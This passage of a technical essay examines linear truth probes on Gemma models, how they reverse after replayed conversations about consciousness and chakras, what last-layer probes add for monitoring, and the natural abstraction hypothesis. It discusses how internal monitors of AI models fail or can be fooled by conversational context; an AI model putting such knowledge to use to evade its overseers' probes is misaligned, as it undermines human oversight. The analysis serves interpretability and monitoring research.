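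To test whether the probe had only learned which answer the model was supposed to give, Lampinen and colleagues retrained it on questions from both contexts, so that it had to label answers correctly on opposite day as well. The new probe still reversed after the conversation about consciousness. It also reversed on questions about chakras after they replayed another conversation, in which the model talks about chakras and finally describes itself as a god. The table gives the share of questions that the largest model (27 billion parameters) answered correctly in each context.

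| Questions | No earlier conversation | Opposite day | After the consciousness conversation | After the chakras conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99.0% | 11.8% | 95.0% | 95.0% |
| The model's identity | 90.0% | 26.7% | 86.7% | 63.3% |
| Consciousness | 86.4% | 45.5% | 36.4% | – |
| Chakras | 77.8% | – | – | 0% |

When the conversation was a debate between two models about whether they were conscious, the probe's verdicts switched back and forth with the side that was speaking. Science-fiction stories had much less effect. The reversal was weaker in the 12-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3 and mostly absent in the smallest one they tested. (Which answers about consciousness are factual is open to dispute, so the chakras conversation is the clearer case.)

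The definitions of linear properties cover every text, including conversations, so a truth direction that works only before a conversation begins does not meet them. However, the all-or-none argument also works for a limited set of texts. A claim explicitly restricted to questions with no earlier conversation therefore transfers to equivalent models just as well as a universal claim.

Even the reversal may be a fact about the distribution. At the last layer, a probe with weights in M has a counterpart in every equivalent model. If the probe's score changes sign after a conversation, the counterpart's score does too. Lampinen and colleagues found the reversal throughout the later layers, so it probably occurs at the last layer.

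Whether the reversal counts as a failure depends on what the probe is meant to predict. A relational probe is meant to predict the model's own replies. All of Gemma's answers about chakras were wrong after that conversation, so a relational probe should reverse too. Lampinen and colleagues wanted their probe to predict what is true, so for their purpose the reversal was a failure.

Another probe might do better. Or the network may store which answer fits its current role and, separately, whether that role is truthful. Truth would then depend on both, just as the color of an Othello disc depends on whether it belongs to the current player and on whose turn it is. A linear probe for truth could work within each role but not across roles.

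Fine-tuning may also be involved. Lampinen and colleagues suggest that their first probe may have picked up the behavior the model treats as correct, which normally coincides with the truth because fine-tuning encourages factual answers. Repeating the experiment on the base model would help test this.

### Is a fact about the distribution less useful?

One can argue that such a finding only redescribes the model's behavior. Knowing that a skull is symmetric doesn't explain how the network draws it. For monitoring, the hope is that internal probes will catch what the outputs hide, but a last-layer probe with weights in M is a function of the outputs. Steering at the last layer also adds little. Replacing f(x) with f(x) + v gives

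p′(y | x) ∝ p(y | x) exp(v·g(y)),

which multiplies each token's probability by a fixed factor and rescales the results. One could do the same from outside the network with a list of factors.

On the other hand, people who use a model mostly care about what it does, and a finding about its distribution describes its behavior in general. Such a finding also applies to any other network with the same distribution, whereas a finding about one network's internals may not hold for the next version. Méloux and colleagues describe a pragmatic position that an explanation must help with prediction and control but needn't be unique. They compare this to classical mechanics, where the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations posit different underlying entities but give identical predictions.

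The objection about monitoring also conflates the text a model writes with its full output distribution. A transcript shows one token at each position, while the distribution includes the probability of every possible next token after every possible text. A last-layer probe can reveal information in the small probabilities even when the transcript doesn't show it, as with the birds' attributes in the distillation experiments.

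The objection is more convincing when the aim is to understand how a network computes its answers. Two networks can compute the same distribution in different ways, so we can't use a fact they must share to determine how either one computes it.

### What access to the internals adds

Reading a fact from the network often takes far less computation than extracting it from the outputs. Suppose a monitor needs the answers to 50 queries of 20 tokens each about a text, from a model with eight billion parameters and vectors of 4,096 coordinates. Running the queries through the model takes 1,000 extra tokens, at roughly eight billion multiplications each. If the model represents the queries linearly, 50 probes on a vector it has already computed need about 200,000 multiplications, roughly 40 million times fewer. The developer has to run the queries on a sample of texts to train the probes, but only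 once.

Probes that take little compute are useful only while they remain accurate, and Lampinen and colleagues' results suggest that they should be retested on long conversations. Asking the model directly in the same conversation would not have been safer, because it got every question about chakras wrong there, but it got 77.8% of the same questions right without the conversation. A monitor could therefore copy a doubtful claim into a fresh context and ask the model about it there, which requires no access to the model's internals.

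Internal access also shows where in the network information is located. A model's outputs may show that it can identify the tense of a sentence, but not at which layer or token it does so. Developers who know the location can build a monitor that reads the information before later layers discard it. Inner vectors can even contain information that never affects the outputs, like the parity coordinate in the first section, but developers who rely on such information have to look for it again in each new network.

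Finally, someone with internal access can change a network's state and observe the effect, but the result needs careful interpretation. Méloux and colleagues describe a dispute about one such method. Makelov and colleagues warned that an intervention may work through "dormant pathways" and so misrepresent the mechanisms the network actually uses. Wu and colleagues replied that the method still predicts and controls behavior. That may be enough for someone who only wants to steer the model, but it doesn't establish how the network works without the intervention.

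Interventions at inner layers can have effects that are impossible at the last layer. Adding a vector to the final embedding changes the log-odds of "Yes" against "No" by the same amount after every text. Lampinen and colleagues steered Gemma before it answered, along a direction that made "Yes" more likely without an earlier conversation. After the chakras conversation, the same intervention made "No" more likely on questions about chakras. On the questions about consciousness, its effect was similar with and without the conversation. A steering vector that works on short prompts, or even in one long conversation, therefore still needs testing in the conversations where people will use it.

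## Using shared linear structure as evidence for natural abstractions

When separately trained models arrive at the same linear structure, it is tempting to conclude that the structure belongs to the world and that any good learner would find it. The *natural abstraction hypothesis* is a general claim of this kind. Wentworth (2021), in *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, divides it into three parts:

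- Abstractability: most physical systems affect distant things only through a summary that is much smaller than the system itself.
- Human-compatibility: these summaries are the concepts people use in everyday thought and language.
- Convergence: learners of many different designs come to use approximately the same summaries.

For example, a gear has an enormous number of atoms, but its rotation angle is enough to predict the rest of the gearbox. If the natural abstraction hypothesis is right, people, language models and other capable learners would all pick out the angle. Shared structure among language models is mostly evidence about whether learners converge in this way.

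### Natural latents

A *latent variable*, or latent, is a quantity that a model uses to explain its observations but does not observe directly, such as the bias of a coin. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, worked out when one learner's latent is certain to translate into another's. Let X₁ and X₂ be two parts of the world that both learners observe. A latent is *natural* over X₁ and X₂ if it meets two conditions:

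- *Mediation*: given the latent, X₁ and X₂ are independent, so the latent accounts for everything that one part reveals about the other.
- *Redundancy*: X₁ alone determines the latent, and so does X₂ alone.

In a gas at equilibrium, the temperature is approximately a natural latent over two well-separated regions. We can estimate it precisely from either region, and once we know it, the details of one region don't help us predict the other. Many pairs of observations have no natural latent. An exact natural latent exists only if X₁ and X₂ have some quantity in common and are otherwise independent.

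Suppose Alice and Bob each have a model of X₁ and X₂. Their models give the same probabilities to all observations but may use different latents, as long as each satisfies mediation. Wentworth and Lorell prove that Alice can be certain her latent is a function of Bob's, whichever he uses, if and only if hers is natural.

To see why a natural latent is enough, note that Alice's latent equals some function of X₁ and also some function of X₂. Given any value of Bob's latent, X₁ and X₂ are independent, so the two functions are too. But the functions are always equal, and independent quantities that are always equal must be constant. So each value of Bob's latent fixes the value of Alice's.

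For the other direction, Bob could use X₁ as his latent, because X₁ and X₂ are independent given X₁. He could also use X₂, for the same reason. Alice's latent must therefore be a function of X₁ and also a function of X₂, which is the redundancy condition.

The first half of this proof uses only the redundancy of Alice's latent, which is useful for text because single concepts rarely satisfy mediation. For example, each half of a long article reveals its language, but the halves also share a topic and an author, and a natural latent would have to contain everything they share. Any latent that satisfies mediation, including Bob's, must still determine the language, though Bob need not store it as a separate variable.

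Wentworth and Lorell allow small violations of both conditions and measure them in bits. In their example, someone flips a coin of unknown bias in two batches of 1,000. The side that comes up more often is nearly always the same in both batches. Without any information, the uncertainty about which side came up more often in the first batch is 1 bit. Knowing the second batch reduces it to 0.058 bits, and the theorem implies that knowing the bias reduces it to at most about 0.12 bits.

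The bound is the mediation error plus twice the redundancy error, and the mediation error is hard to keep small for text. Suppose English and Italian are equally common, and either half of an article identifies the language with 99.9% certainty, leaving about 0.011 bits of uncertainty. If Bob's latent lacks one bit of other information that the halves share, such as whether the author writes in the first person, the bound exceeds 1 bit, which is the entire uncertainty about the language. The theorem then guarantees nothing, although Bob's latent may well still contain the language.

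### Comparing the theorems

Both theorems start from two models with equal predictions, but they restrict the models in different ways.

| | All or none | Natural latents |
|---|---|---|
| Predictions that must agree | The next token after every text | The joint distribution of X₁ and X₂ |
| Restriction on both models | Scores are dot products of finite vectors | Each latent satisfies mediation |
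| Condition on the data | None | One latent also satisfies redundancy |
| Conclusion | Invertible matrices relate the identified subspaces | One latent is a function of the other |
| Form of the translation | Linear, in both directions | Any function, in both directions if both latents are natural |
| What can be approximate | The outputs, if they are close in logit distance | Mediation and redundancy |

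We can compare them more directly by letting X₁ be the text so far and X₂ the next token. A model's embedding satisfies mediation, because the token's probabilities depend on the text only through f(x). It doesn't satisfy redundancy, because a single token contains very little information about the embedding. Only a constant satisfies redundancy exactly, because the exponential gives every token a positive probability after every text. A quantity that can be determined from the text alone, and also from the token alone, must therefore have the same value for every combination of text and token.

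The natural-latent theorem therefore gives no guarantee about embeddings, whereas the theorem of Marconato and colleagues does. This is because Bob may use the next token itself as his latent, but a next-token predictor must compute its embedding from the text. With this restriction, the guarantee no longer requires redundancy. A diverse model's embedding is a linear function of d log-odds, so any summary of the text that is sufficient to predict the next token also determines the embedding. If the summary is another diverse model's embedding of the same dimension, the relation is linear because both models compute their logits as dot products.

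The all-or-none result thus depends on how the models compute their predictions and would hold for any data. Wentworth and Lorell's result applies to a much wider range of learners but requires a particular regularity in the data, so neither theorem implies the other.

### How linear structure could support the hypothesis

Chan, Lang and Jenner (2023), in *Natural Abstractions*, criticize the theory for treating concepts purely as information and ignoring how learners encode them. For example, the output of an invertible function contains all the information about its input, but recovering the input can be practically impossible even when the function is easy to compute. Similarly, Alice's latent could be a function of Bob's that nobody can compute in practice.

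Linear identifiability fills this gap in a special case. If two diverse models have the same outputs and the same d, a matrix translates between their final embeddings, and one can calculate this matrix from d texts with linearly independent embeddings. The hypothesis can help people understand what a network has learned only if this sort of easy translation exists.

Wentworth and Lorell also cite evidence from outside the theorems. Children learn new words from a handful of examples, so they must already have narrowed down what a word could mean. Neural networks contain many interpretable features, and researchers have had some success merging separately trained networks. Shared linear structure is consistent with this evidence, but there are several reasons to doubt that it adds much support for natural abstractions.

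### Why would learners agree in the first place?

Both theorems assume that the learners make the same predictions, but much of what the hypothesis has to explain is how different learners would come to do so. Agreement in concepts is still a substantive result, because learners that make the same predictions could have different concepts. Wentworth and Lorell begin with Quine's observation that theories with the same testable consequences can differ radically in their internal structure. Their theorem also requires agreement on only two parts of the world, so it could apply to a person and a language model that agree about how the halves of an article relate but disagree about everything else.

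Chan and colleagues pointed out in 2023 that no theorem showed that training or natural selection leads learners to natural abstractions. Wentworth and Lorell offer two informal arguments. A natural latent is the smallest latent that satisfies mediation, so a predictor with limited capacity should tend to keep it and discard the rest. It is also the largest quantity that satisfies redundancy, so a learner that has to work with some of its inputs missing should tend to rely on it. Both arguments are plausible, but they don't establish what a network trained by gradient descent will do.

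Another of the 2023 criticisms is now weaker. It was that the earlier theorems concerned what remains predictable at infinite distance, while a gear's speed matters to someone a few feet away and is irrelevant in another galaxy. The newer theorem applies to two finite parts of the world and has explicit error bounds.

### Meaningless structure

Since the all-or-none theorem also covers random strings, equivalent models can share a linear property that corresponds to no concept.

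Natural latents have the same limitation. In an example from *Natural Latents: The Concepts* (2024), Alice draws random purple and green lines, and Bob receives a copy with the purple lines erased and adds random purple lines of his own. The green lines, though random, are an exact natural latent over the two finished pictures, because each picture contains them and the pictures have nothing else in common.

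A supporter of the hypothesis can accept this and treat natural latents as building blocks for a fuller theory of concepts. The green lines are natural because several observers could recover them, even if the lines are unimportant. But then finding the same linear feature in many models is not enough to show that it is one of the categories into which the world naturally divides.

### Directions and mixtures

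Chan and colleagues separate the claim that learners use similar information from the further claim that they divide it into the same, roughly discrete concepts. One can estimate a gear's speed and temperature from any small patch of it, and therefore any weighted sum of the two, but nobody uses "speed plus three times temperature" as a concept. They note that no theorem available at the time showed that natural abstractions are discrete.

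Linear identifiability shows that equivalent diverse models share the space containing two concepts, up to a linear map, but it doesn't single out the directions that people name. Suppose u·f(x) gives the log-odds of English against Italian, and v·f(x) gives those of past against present tense. Then (u + v)·f(x) is equally linear, and every equivalent diverse model has a counterpart to it. The newer natural-latent theorem has a similar gap, since a learner could replace speed and temperature with their sum and difference without losing information.

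One possible reply is to look at more than one pair of observations. The gear's housing has the same temperature as the gear but doesn't turn, while a distant wheel on the same belt turns with the gear but may be much colder. Temperature is therefore redundant over the first pair, speed over the second, and a mixture of the two over neither. In text, an article's language stays the same throughout, but its tense may change between paragraphs. Regularities like these might identify particular directions, although a probe trained on one model wouldn't reveal these regularities.

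This reply depends on how we divide the world into parts. Chan and colleagues describe two particles whose positions always have the same sign, so each particle's position reveals the sign of the other's. If we describe the pair by its center of mass and the distance between the particles, this redundancy disappears. Defenders can answer that physical influences are local, so separate regions of space are more natural parts than combinations such as a center of mass. But physicists use both descriptions, and it is unclear which parts a learner with very different senses would start from.

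### The world's categories or ours

Language models may share linear structure because they all learned human categories from human text. Proponents of natural abstractions would reply that human categories are themselves good evidence about the world, since people also had to predict it. That may be true, but models trained on human text are then not independent evidence. Ten models that learned the word "tree" from people add little evidence beyond the fact that people find the concept useful.

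Evidence from other kinds of learners is therefore more valuable. The OthelloGPT network, trained on random legal games, linearly represented pieces as "mine or yours", although researchers had first looked for "black or white". The rules of the game seem to have favored a concept that nobody had supplied. Chan and colleagues also mention neurons that respond to lines of a particular orientation, which biologists have found in fruit flies, pigeons, turtles and macaques. However, only some mammals have these neurons arranged in pinwheels in the visual cortex, and detecting lines is much simpler than having a concept of a tree.

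The evidence from artificial networks is also mixed. Image networks often learn similar features, and researchers can often align their internal representations. But an early study, Li et al. (2015), found some features that appeared in only one network. Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) trained small networks on a mathematical task and found that the networks learned different representations in different orders, even with the same architecture and order of training data.

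### Shared geometry in models with different outputs

*The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable* (Picozzi, 2026) makes a much larger comparison, covering ten language models with between 70 million and 7 billion parameters. Some are transformers, and others are recurrent or state-space models, which carry information forward in a running summary of the text. The models come from seven training pipelines and use four tokenizers, so they are not distribution-equivalent.

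Picozzi compares them through distances between their predictions:

1. Give every model the same texts and record its next-token distribution after each one.
2. For each pair of texts, compute the Fisher–Rao distance between the model's two distributions p and q. Up to a constant factor, it is arccos Σ_y √(p(y) q(y)).
3. Rank the pairs of texts from nearest to farthest, and correlate the ranking with those of the other models.

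This works even for models with different vocabularies, because each distance compares two distributions from the same model. The matrix swap does not affect the result. The average rank correlation between models was 0.88, compared with 0.62 for ordinary distances between hidden states in a middle layer and 0.61 in the last layer. To check that tokenizers were not responsible, Picozzi also converted each next-token distribution into a distribution over the next byte of text. The correlation between models with different tokenizers was then 0.91.

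The models agree on which texts are similar even though their predictions for individual texts often differ. Between models with the same tokenizer, the median distance between the square roots of the probabilities ranged from 0.30 to 0.71, out of a maximum of 1.41. The ranking can also reveal differences between models with a small KL divergence. In the earlier example with "easy" and "lucky", the KL divergence was only 0.00045, but the two models differ on which pair of texts is farthest apart, and their rank correlation would be −0.5.

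However, the 0.88 figure measures agreement between the models' predictions. It makes the theorems' shared assumption more plausible but doesn't test whether the models use the same concepts internally. The lower figures for hidden states don't show that the concepts differ, because the matrix swap can change those distances.

A test with linear probes addresses the hypothesis more directly. Picozzi trained a probe on one model's representations to sort texts into eight semantic categories, then applied it to other models. It was correct 66% of the time, compared with 72% within the same model and 12.5% by chance. Accuracy was 70% when the transfer used only the geometry the models share, and below chance when it used only the geometry specific to each model. The useful information for these categories therefore seems to lie almost entirely in the shared geometry. However, eight categories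 are a coarse test, and they were presumably human categories to begin with.

Another experiment in the same paper helps identify the source of the agreement. Picozzi trained transformers and two kinds of recurrent network on pairs of artificial languages. The two languages in each pair had the same token frequencies and were equally predictable, but had different rules for which token followed which text. Changing the language reproduced more than 99% of the intended difference in geometry, while changing the architecture made almost no difference.

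This result supports convergence, because networks of different designs learned nearly the same geometry from the same language. But it also strengthens the objection about human categories, because the geometry depended on the language, and these languages did not describe anything. Networks trained on human text could likewise share a geometry because of the language they learned from, whether or not its categories match divisions in the world.

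Picozzi's comparison with a vision model trained without language partly addresses this. The distances between the vision model's representations had a rank correlation of 0.39 with the distances in two language models. Controlling for which words occur together in text removed only 16% of the association, so the agreement doesn't seem to come only from word statistics. But it is much weaker than the agreement between language models, and image collections also reflect people's choices about what to photograph.

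Larger models' predictions are also more like people's. Picozzi measured how far apart in meaning models' and people's sentence completions were. The average squared distance fell from about 0.34 for a model with 70 million parameters to 0.30 for one with 2.8 billion. This is weak evidence for natural abstractions, because a model that gets better at predicting human text should produce more humanlike completions under either explanation.

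### Observations that would help decide

Training more copies of one model on the same text would add little evidence for natural abstractions, because copies with the same outputs must share the relevant linear properties anyway.

A better experiment would separate the world from the language that describes it. One could simulate a simple world of objects and invent two languages for it, one with words for shapes and the other with words for materials. The descriptions in each language would need to contain enough indirect evidence about the unnamed property. If models trained on either language developed linear directions for both shape and material, this would favor the hypothesis. If each model represented only the property that its language has words for, the structure that real language models share would seem more likely to come from human text.

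Wentworth's original plan uses a detailed physical simulation instead of language. Researchers calculate which information about one region of the simulation matters far away, and check whether that information is small in quantity and recognizable to people. They then train various learners on the same simulation and look for the same quantities inside them. Chan and colleagues noted in 2023 that nobody had run a major experiment of this kind, almost two years after Wentworth announced the project.

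The claim that concepts are discrete needs its own test, because a probe can read a mixture of speed and temperature as easily as either one alone. One could train networks that can store only one number about a gear, and gradually shift their task from depending mostly on the gear's speed to depending mostly on its temperature. It would support discrete concepts if the stored number switched abruptly from speed to temperature, and count against them if it passed smoothly through every mixture of the two.

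Finding an accurate predictor that lacks a concept it should have would also be informative. Suppose a network predicts the second half of an article from a stored summary of the first, and either half is enough to identify the article's language. If the summary satisfies mediation, the theorem implies that it contains the language. If even a flexible nonlinear probe couldn't find the language there, the summary would probably be missing some of the information the halves share. This wouldn't contradict the theorem, which assumes mediation, but if it happened often in networks that predict well, natural latents would be a poor guide to what trained networks learn.
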